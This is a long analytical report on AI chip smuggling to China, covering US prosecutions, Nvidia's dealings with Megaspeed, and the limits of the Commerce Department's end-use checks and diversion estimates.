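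Liaw, 71, has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be material to the defence. If the March date holds, Sun could testify before his own sentencing. Chang remains at large.

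Super Micro is not a defendant. It cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its trade compliance programme. In August 2026 it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. This is plausible if the indictment is accurate, because the alleged deception targeted the company's own staff. But the company made $2.5 billion in sales to this customer, and its compliance team raised doubts during those sales.

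### The new charges of December 2026

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert Nvidia-based servers to China, including on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers.

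Shao allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China. The US attorney general said that Shao used his own companies as a front to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. The indictment appears to be the first time that US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the accusations.

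If the allegations are true, the company named on an order could hide a second company, which could in turn hide its own customers. A seller might confirm that the declared buyer exists, has an office and belongs to the people it names, but still not learn who it is buying for. An end-user statement does not have to include the source of the money used to pay for the goods.

The new charges also show that the threat of prison has limits, since authorities cannot arrest two of the four men named in the case.

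### Other prosecutions

The largest case in which the main exporter pleaded guilty involved false statements about the goods as well as the customer. A Houston-area businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misstated what the goods were and where they were going. They received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

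Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation. They alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. End-user statements offer little protection against this kind of lie, because ordinary computer parts seldom need a licence. A freight company or customs officer who believes the description has no reason to ask who the end user is.

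Some of the charges in these cases came in criminal complaints, which carry less weight than indictments because no grand jury has yet considered the evidence. A complaint typically rests on one investigator's sworn account. For example, BIS special agent Fox (2025) swore the *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* in Houston in November 2025.

The disguise in the Tampa case was much cruder. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of four people who had allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a property deal despite its name. Prosecutors said that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China via Malaysia and Thailand, and that law enforcement stopped two later shipments of H100s and H200s.

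An order for AI chips from an estate agent is an obvious red flag, but red-flag rules rely on the seller wanting to notice it. Here, as in the Super Micro case, prosecutors accused someone on the selling side. One of the four accused ran the Alabama electronics company that supplied the chips.

A complaint filed in Los Angeles in August 2025 accused two people of exporting chips to China through ALX Solutions, a company founded soon after the October 2022 controls. Its shipments went to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, while its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China. A 2023 invoice for about $28.4 million named a customer in Singapore. According to the complaint, a US export control officer stationed there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer was not at the address given. Visiting one address was enough to cast doubt on the invoice because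 nobody had set up a convincing site there, whereas Company-1 allegedly had a warehouse full of boxes ready.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the servers. The country's law minister said the transactions were worth about $390 million and that police had acted on an anonymous tip. Because the charge is fraud on the supplier, prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of American export law. An end-user statement therefore has more legal force than a private promise, at least where the buyer's own government is willing to act.

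The table compares the cases in which the false statement is known in some detail. It gives dates for the legal steps because the cases are at different stages.

| Case | Value | False statement | Who made it | What exposed or contradicted it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | About $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in weeks | Company-1 was the end user | Allegedly Company-1's executives with people at the seller | First trigger not announced; later, camera footage of the replicas | Sun pleaded guilty (October 2026); Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao at large |
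| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Wrong goods and destinations on shipping papers | The exporter and others | Payments from China were part of the evidence | Owner and company pleaded guilty (October 2025); two others charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | At least $3.89 million in transfers from China | False destination, behind a front company | Allegedly the buyers | Payments from China; law enforcement stopped two shipments | Four people indicted (November 2025) |
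| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | A customer in Singapore | Allegedly the exporter | Export and payment records; an officer could not confirm the customer | Two people charged by complaint (August 2025) |
| Server suppliers, Singapore | About $390 million | The declared end user would keep the servers | Allegedly the buyers | Anonymous tip | Three men charged with fraud (February 2025) |

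In the three American cases outside New York, payments from China or Hong Kong were inconsistent with the paperwork. Payment records are harder for an exporter to invent than a customer's name because banks create them for their own purposes. But the seller may never see these records if the money passes through an intermediary first.

One prosecution offers some evidence that sellers' checks can work. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. Nvidia said the complaint showed its due diligence working well, because the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs [AI chips] from us". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its claim covers only its own sales. A buyer it refuses can try a reseller. Still, a false story reportedly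 failed before the chips shipped, and such failures rarely become public unless prosecutors bring charges.

The newest of the large American cases is also one of the biggest. In the autumn of 2026, shortly before Sun's plea, federal authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade, a California technology company, over more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Like most of the accusations described here, this one has not yet gone before a jury.

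### Why prosecutions cannot give a failure rate

Every case described here involves an alleged deception, because prosecutors do not charge people for accurate certificates. The cases therefore say nothing directly about how many certificates are false. That number depends on how often the authorities find and charge a false one:

number of cases = certificates × share that are false × share of false ones that lead to charges.

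Suppose that buyers and exporters had signed 10,000 certificates for AI servers, and that seven of them had led to prosecutions. If the authorities catch 70 per cent of false certificates, then 10 of the 10,000 were false, or 0.1 per cent. If they catch 1 per cent, then 700 were false, or 7 per cent. The same seven cases fit both, and someone who reads only court documents cannot tell which is nearer the truth. (The 10,000 is an invented figure, and a real case can involve many certificates.)

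The cases that reach court are also not typical of all diversion. American prosecutors are more likely to bring a case when the scheme involves an American supplier, warehouse or executive than when a trading company in one Asian country sells to a company in another and every participant stays abroad. This may partly explain why people on the selling side appear so often in these cases. If the allegations are true, the cases show that insiders can defeat a certificate, but not that most diversions need an insider.

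A careful diverter with a real data centre and leases, and only a few missing servers, is harder to find than a property company that buys AI chips. The prosecuted schemes may therefore be less careful or larger than those that nobody has noticed.

The length of the schemes gives a rough idea of how long a false statement can last. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, about 22 months before BIS froze shipments to Company-1. The complaint in Los Angeles covers nearly three years, from October 2022 to July 2025, while the Houston defendants admitted to conduct that lasted about eight months. These figures probably overstate how quickly the system catches false statements, because they leave out schemes that are still running. The Super Micro scheme also allegedly moved $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks, so an investigation that succeeds after two years may come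 too late to keep the computing power out of China.

Adding up the dollar values in these cases would not give a reliable estimate of diversion, because some figures cover sales, some cover exports and attempted exports, and others cover payments. Some cases could also involve the same servers, since servers pass through several companies. The number of cases rose during 2025 and 2026, which could mean that more firms were lying or that more investigators were looking into diversion.

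The cases can establish only a minimum amount of false certification. Whatever happens in the contested cases, the Houston pleas establish that false export paperwork covered at least $160 million worth of shipments and attempted shipments of advanced chips. To estimate how often certificates are false, officials would have to check a random sample, including certificates from buyers nobody suspects.

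## Sellers' own customer checks and the Megaspeed investigation

A chip seller can check a buyer's declaration long before an official or a prosecutor sees it. Before the first sale, the seller can find out who owns the buyer, how the buyer earns its money and whether it has a data centre large enough for the order. After delivery, the seller can visit the site and look for the servers. It can stop supplying the buyer at any time, even on suspicions too weak to hold up in court. Nvidia vetted, visited and eventually blocked Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became its largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China anyway.

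### A new company with billions to spend

Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Nvidia accepted it as a customer in 2023. The New York Times estimated its later purchases at nearly $2 billion, made through a Malaysian subsidiary, according to CryptoRank. Bloomberg's analysis of customs records put them at no less than $4.6 billion, or roughly 136,000 chips, according to Dubitsky (2026) in *Nvidia*, a newsletter that is very hostile to the company.

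Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described the original vetting to two House committees under oath on December 2, 2026. The committees' chairmen asked whether Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership by a "shell company" had seemed suspicious. Teter replied that the process "did not find any red flags", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *US lawmakers release transcript of talk with Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

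A former gaming company with no revenue and an unclear owner, ordering chips on this scale, comes close to the standard red flag of a customer whose order does not fit its business. Neither the lack of revenue nor the unclear ownership proves much alone, because most new cloud companies have little revenue when they order their first servers and many legitimate businesses use holding companies. But a seller that saw all these facts in 2023 had good reason to ask where the money was coming from.

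The Financial Times later found, according to Dubitsky, that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that Megaspeed also leased computing capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites. In December 2025, Nvidia reportedly said that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

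Nvidia could be right about the shareholders and still have missed the most important relationship. The headquarters test in the export rules concerns parent companies, so it does not cover a lender, even one that has a claim on the whole business and is also a leading customer. Renting capacity to a Chinese company was also generally lawful until the November 2026 rule. A compliance officer who asked only what the rules required might therefore have approved Megaspeed in good faith. However, C4ADS, a research organisation that traces illicit networks, listed Megaspeed under "opaque corporate ownership structures" in a September 2026 study (C4ADS (2026)).

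### The investigation and Nvidia's response

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published their own chronology in a joint statement on November 16. The table lists it alongside Nvidia's actions over the same period.

| Date | US government | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Vets Megaspeed, finds no red flags and accepts it as a customer |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity; checks on shipments follow late in the year | Knows about the late-2024 checks |
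| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore police check Megaspeed on site and interview its chief executive; Justice then takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to the two departments |
| October 2025 | | Says publicly that its site visits found nothing wrong; blocks sales to Megaspeed, according to Teter |
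| November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, its trade blacklist | Blocks other companies linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive |
| December 2026 | Prosecutors charge Shuwei Shao with diverting servers, including on Megaspeed's behalf | Its chief executive and general counsel testify to Congress |

Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao, whom prosecutors added to the Super Micro case, faces three conspiracy counts with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. As of December 8, 2026, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. No court has so far found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Scribner reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang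 broke the law.

Accounts differ on what happened to the Commerce Department's inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce paused it at prosecutors' request, which would be normal once a criminal investigation had begun. Both could be partly true. Teter confirmed that he had contacted a senior BIS official about Megaspeed and then asked the agency's enforcement staff about the case. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

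### What the site visits could show

In October 2025, The New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia told CNBC, in a statement that MEXC reprinted, that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites "yet again earlier this week" and confirmed that the company ran "a small commercial cloud".

"Small" seems the wrong word for purchases of this size. The customs figures work out to an average price of about $34,000 a chip ($4.6 billion ÷ 136,000). At that price, even the lower estimate of $2 billion would buy about 59,000 chips, enough for some 7,400 eight-chip servers. At 10 kilowatts each, those servers would draw 74 megawatts before cooling. Either Nvidia called a large business small, or its staff had seen only part of what Megaspeed had bought.

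Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when checking Megaspeed's data centres, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as chips being in storage or in buildings that Nvidia did not visit. But Nvidia could not have found the gap by walking through a working data centre, because the missing chips were somewhere else. To find them, a seller has to start from its list of shipped serial numbers and ask to see particular chips.

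It does not have to see them all. If a tenth of the chips were missing and Nvidia had picked 30 serial numbers at random from its shipping records, the chance that at least one of them would be missing is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

Teter testified that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). That caveat is fair for small losses, because if only 50 of 136,000 chips were missing, the same sample would include one of them about 1 per cent of the time. But a modest random check would have exposed a gap of tens of thousands, provided that Megaspeed let the staff see the chips they chose.

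According to Teter, Nvidia staff visited a Megaspeed facility in Malaysia in October 2025 and reported that they could not open the crates there. Megaspeed had told them that the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection. Teter said he then ordered a block on Megaspeed because he wanted his people "to be able to get in there and see everything". He did not need proof that the chips were missing, because a seller can refuse to supply a buyer that does not satisfy it.

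The refusal also makes Nvidia's later statements less reassuring. In December 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson reportedly said that the company had found no evidence of diversion. That may have been accurate, but two months earlier Megaspeed had prevented Nvidia from looking where evidence was most likely to be.

### A block that did not stop the chips

Nvidia's witnesses gave different accounts of when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang told senators that sales stopped in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Teter was certain of a block in October but unsure whether there was an earlier one. He also said that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". Nvidia did not notify the government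 of the October block either.

The date matters because each possible date exposes a different weakness. If Nvidia first acted in October, it kept Megaspeed as a customer for four months after BIS agents had inspected the company and five months after Commerce had asked for its sales records. If it acted in June, the block did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of them after the cutoff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

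Those chips may have come from server makers, which supply much of Southeast Asia. Nvidia may never have told the server makers about the block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A no-sell list that Nvidia doesn't share stops only its own sales. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker that it knows will supply a cloud company engaged in diversion. But a server maker that doesn't know about the block has no reason to treat the customer differently, and may keep accepting its end-user statements.

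Sharing the list would have burdened Nvidia very little. If it worried about a defamation suit or about exposing a commercial relationship, it could have told server makers only that it would not supply chips for a named customer. BIS could also require sellers to report such blocks, which would give investigators a warning from the people who know the customer best.

The committee's summary raises another doubt about Nvidia's standards. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) as a sign of smuggling. Fifty missing chips could easily be a clerical error for a customer with 136,000, but they would be most of the order for a customer with 64. A fixed allowance would also let someone divert chips in small lots through many companies, so any allowance ought to depend on the size of the purchase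 and whether the customer keeps losing chips.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the two House chairmen said there were "real questions on whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems". This is a political judgment by two advocates of tighter controls, and no agency has made it a formal finding. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, replied that nobody at the company had raised concerns that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he did not know of any diversion "even today". He added that the chips have no inherent tracking mechanism, and compared Nvidia to Dell, which cannot say where all its laptops are.

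The comparison with laptops is weak. An AI server costs hundreds of times as much as a laptop and needs a specially equipped building, and Nvidia had already sent staff to this customer's premises. Dell also has no legal reason to care where most of its laptops end up.

### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). This was a concession from Nvidia, which had repeatedly answered questions about Megaspeed by saying it had found no evidence of diversion.

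Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the committee that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. This defence covers only belief, while the knowledge standard also covers awareness of a high probability of diversion. A company could truthfully make the same statement whether it checked every customer rigorously or avoided learning anything that might change its mind.

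Nvidia has since created the posts of Chief Compliance Officer and Vice President of Global Intelligence, and its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The company also offers Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggled chips. Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government.

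The effect of the new posts will depend on who can overrule the people in them. Until now, Nvidia's compliance department has reported to Teter's legal team. Huang had testified that Teter had "ultimate control" of export compliance, but Teter called it a "team and companywide effort", so it is unclear who made the final decision on a big customer. In his statement, Huang said the Chief Security Officer will report directly to him, but he didn't say who the Chief Compliance Officer will report to. At Super Micro, a senior executive allegedly removed holds that compliance staff had placed on shipments. A board committee could prevent that if compliance staff report to it directly and lifting a hold requires its consent.

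The independence of the Megaspeed review was especially questionable because Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation). Teter told the committee that one "must consider the possibility" that Huang wanted him to approach the US government as a favour to Alice Huang.

### Paid not to look, or unable to see

Critics of Nvidia think it had a strong incentive not to look closely at a customer spending billions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". According to Oreskovic, Huang says diversion happens too far down the chain, at the level of the "customer's customer's customer".

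Sellers have a financial incentive not to investigate customers, but its size depends on whether they could sell the chips to someone else. Suppose Nvidia makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and sees a 10 per cent chance that a customer buying $4.6 billion of chips is diverting them. If an investigation would reveal any diversion and end the sales, investigating costs Nvidia $230 million in expected profit ($4.6 billion × 0.5 × 0.1). If another buyer would take nine-tenths of the chips at the same price, the expected cost falls to $23 million. Nvidia's chips were scarce for much of this period, so the company as a whole probably had less to lose from refusing Megaspeed than the headline figures suggest.

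That is less true of the people and firms nearer the sale. A regional sales manager may get no credit when the chips go to a data centre in Texas instead. A server maker that turns a customer away may lose the business to a rival selling much the same machine. The conflict of interest is therefore likely to be strongest among resellers and server makers, which Nvidia also relies on to know the final customer. In late 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to audit whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought (Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025)). Either firm could have lost customers if its audit found servers missing.

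Nvidia had a different kind of conflict over H200 sales to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a senior BIS official sent Teter draft security conditions for those sales around early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with US agencies. Governments often consult industry about whether a rule is workable, but in this case the seller that would have to police the conditions was also speaking for the buyers.

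Huang's explanation fits the orders that Shao allegedly placed for Megaspeed through his own companies. But Nvidia had known Megaspeed itself since 2023. It had vetted the company and visited its buildings, and it knew that the government was checking its shipments. The explanation therefore doesn't account for any chips missing from Megaspeed's declared purchases.

Other evidence shows that Nvidia can find out who its direct buyers sell to when it tries. Teter testified that the company had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers. Reporters also learned a good deal about Megaspeed without any power to demand documents. For The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, they visited sites in four countries, reviewed shipment records and interviewed more than 30 people. Business listings led them to a near-empty office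 in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. The reporters had hindsight and could spend months on one company, whereas a compliance team has thousands of customers. Still, Megaspeed was the largest customer in the region, and few others could have deserved more of the team's time.

The public evidence suggests that a seller with Nvidia's bargaining power can sometimes find out where its chips go after the first buyer. That doesn't mean Nvidia deliberately avoided finding out. A company's checks can be weak because it is growing quickly, because its lawyers ask only what the rules require, or because nobody is assigned to compare imports with what the site visits found.

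The 2023 vetting file would do most to settle the question. If Nvidia's staff recorded the missing revenue and unclear ownership but approved Megaspeed without following up, the incentive explanation becomes much more likely. If they asked about ownership and funding and received convincing false documents, Huang's explanation becomes much more likely. Records of rejected customers would also help. A team under commercial pressure should reject large orders less often than small ones with similar warning signs, while a team that lacks information should make mistakes at about the same rate for orders of any size.

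The new duty to inquire offers another way to test whether sellers miss bad customers through carelessness or lack of information. Since November 2026, sellers have had more to lose from a careless check, but they have no new powers to investigate their customers. If they start using the same databases and site visits to find many more bad customers, they could have found them earlier, but if the number hardly changes, they probably lacked the information. Senators have already demanded all of Nvidia's records on Megaspeed, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026).

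## Government end-use checks and estimates of diversion

BIS can check a seller's claims about a buyer by sending an officer to the declared address to see whether the goods are there. These end-use checks are the government's most direct test of a certificate, but BIS makes fewer than 2,000 a year across all dual-use goods and targets them at higher-risk cases. Several research groups have instead estimated how many controlled chips have reached China.

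### How a check works

BIS makes pre-licence checks before goods ship, to establish that the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications, in which an officer can ask to see the goods. The most detailed public account of the procedure is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus.

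BIS employees called export compliance specialists choose the targets of end-use checks. They search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. They go through millions of records largely by hand, a task that a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS issues guidance on priorities each year, but most of the specialists whom the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

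AI servers are even harder to find this way, because servers shipped between two foreign countries never appear in US export filings. A specialist needs a licence record, a tip or intelligence to pick one for a check. The licence requirement of November 2026 should help, since every lawful sale that needs a licence will leave a record with the US government.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. Buyers need some notice to find the right staff and documents, but a dishonest buyer can use that time to prepare, as prosecutors say Super Micro's customer did with its replica servers.

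American officers need the host government's permission to inspect premises abroad, and China used to limit that access. Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the Chinese ministry sometimes gave officers only half a day to complete a check. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government's inaction delays a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it moves the company to the Entity List. According to Export Compliance Daily, a BIS official later said that the policy had improved Chinese cooperation.

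A cooperative host government can help enforce the controls as well as give American officials access. Singapore's police joined BIS agents on the Megaspeed visit of June 2025, and Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). Malaysian customs officers can stop a container from leaving the country, which visiting American officials cannot do.

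Before an end-use check, specialists try to get the licence, shipping documents, invoice and product description from the exporter, so that the officer can compare them with what the buyer presents. At the site, the officer looks for the goods and checks whether the buyer is using them as declared. The officer then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because he or she could not find the company or it would not cooperate.

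A supervisor in BIS decides the final rating, often with little supporting evidence. Of 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping records or other evidence in the central case system. For seven of them, the specialists could not find any documents, including the officer's trip report.

### What follows a bad result

After an unfavourable check, the specialist is supposed to open an investigative lead and add the company to an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of later licence applications. The company also goes on the watch list after an unverified check, and the specialist can nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

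Exporters cannot use any licence exception to supply a company on the Unverified List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For goods that need no licence, they must first obtain a signed statement from the company, so a company whose declaration BIS could not confirm has to sign another one. *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the current rule in the eCFR, requires the company to declare the end use, end user and final country, and to promise not to pass the goods to anyone forbidden to have them.

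The new statement adds a promise to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the past five years. A company normally leaves the list only when BIS completes a check, so a real business has a good reason to let the officer in, but a shell company that has already delivered the goods and closed does not.

The Entity List is the heavier sanction, because exporters need a licence to supply the companies on it. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a company can be added for blocking an end-use check or giving the officer false information.

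Many bad results never led to these consequences. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that specialists had failed to put 15 of 94 unverified parties on the watch list and had added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. Eight of the 94 checks led to an addition to the Unverified List. One company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

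The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar neglect of checks in China and Hong Kong. Of 642 post-shipment checks BIS had selected over five years, 99 were still open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and 38 of the others had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

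Political decisions can also interrupt the process. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, and had reportedly declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. It had added 465 entries in 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the list is public, so the gap of more than nine months is easy to confirm. The gap makes end-use checks a weaker deterrent, because a buyer that doesn't expect to be listed has less to fear from a bad rating. BIS added Megaspeed to the list in November 2026, about 17 months after agents had visited it.

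### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The year before, its officers conducted just over 1,400 in 60 countries, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), which proposes stationing more officers abroad. The annual report's enforcement summary does not include the results of the checks, the number that concerned AI chips or the number that took place in Southeast Asia.

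Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for each pre-licence check. This ratio matters more now that BIS has chosen licensing as its main control on chips for Southeast Asia. Unless BIS makes many more visits before approval, its licence officers will mostly be judging applications from documents.

Officers posted abroad conducted about 88 per cent of the checks, or some 1,620. Kamlager-Dove counted 11 such officers as of 2025, which works out at nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week, including time for travel and reports. At that pace, an officer has little time to count servers in a large data centre.

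In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee, the head of BIS said the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas in July 2026 and asked for 65 (Kessler, 2026). He also asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The request for BIS as a whole was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq.

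BIS has lacked workforce planning and investigative capacity as well as money. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. Kessler said his enforcement officials already had more leads than they could handle. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened during the period of the Russia audit, and a case generally takes four to five years. New officers abroad will produce more leads, so BIS will also need investigators at home to pursue them.

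According to the inspector general's China audit, BIS selected 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, about one for every 10,000 of the nearly 1.8 million exports there. If BIS had chosen shipments at random, a company that received 100 of them would have had about a 1 per cent chance of facing any check, well below the 9 per cent threshold for the established firm in the earlier example.

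BIS objects to such comparisons, and told the auditors that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk. The objection is fair, especially for AI servers, because a few large buyers account for much of the computing power and a few hundred well-chosen visits a year could cover most of it. The useful measure would be the share of exported computing power that officers have checked in person, which BIS does not report.

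### Why bad results are not a failure rate

The Russia audit gives the clearest published breakdown of results.

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Not favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 18 per cent |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 20 per cent |
| Both years | 676 | 544 | 38 | 94 | 20 per cent |

BIS cited the figure of almost 20 per cent as a sign that its checks work. Only 38 of the 676 checks, about 6 per cent, found signs of a violation. The rest of the 20 per cent are cases that officers could not settle, which can include honest companies that had moved or whose government refused access. The figure therefore does not show that a fifth of end-user statements are false, even among those on goods at risk of reaching Russia.

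An agency that chooses which certificates to check by risk will find a higher share of false ones than exists overall. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 certificates look risky and that 15 of those are false, along with nine of the other 900. An agency that checks only the risky ones will find that 15 per cent are false, although the true rate is 2.4 per cent. A better-informed agency would report a still higher rate from the same certificates, which is one reason to be careful when comparing programmes. The State Department's checks on arms exports also look for diversion, and "less than one-third" of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That rate may be high because arms buyers lie more often or because the State Department picks its targets better.

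Other errors lower the published rates, because an officer can give a favourable rating to a site full of convincing replica servers, or to genuine servers that are shipped to China a month later. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so adjusting the published rates for the choice of targets is not enough to produce a failure rate.

An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List and a similar list of military end users, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The reports will add some data, but only on checks of companies that BIS already distrusts. They will not cover new cloud companies with no record, whose end-user statements are harder to assess.

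### How many servers an officer needs to see

The kind of random check that Nvidia could have made at Megaspeed would work for a government officer too. If a fraction *f* of the servers on the exporter's list has gone, a server picked at random is present with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* random picks are all present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

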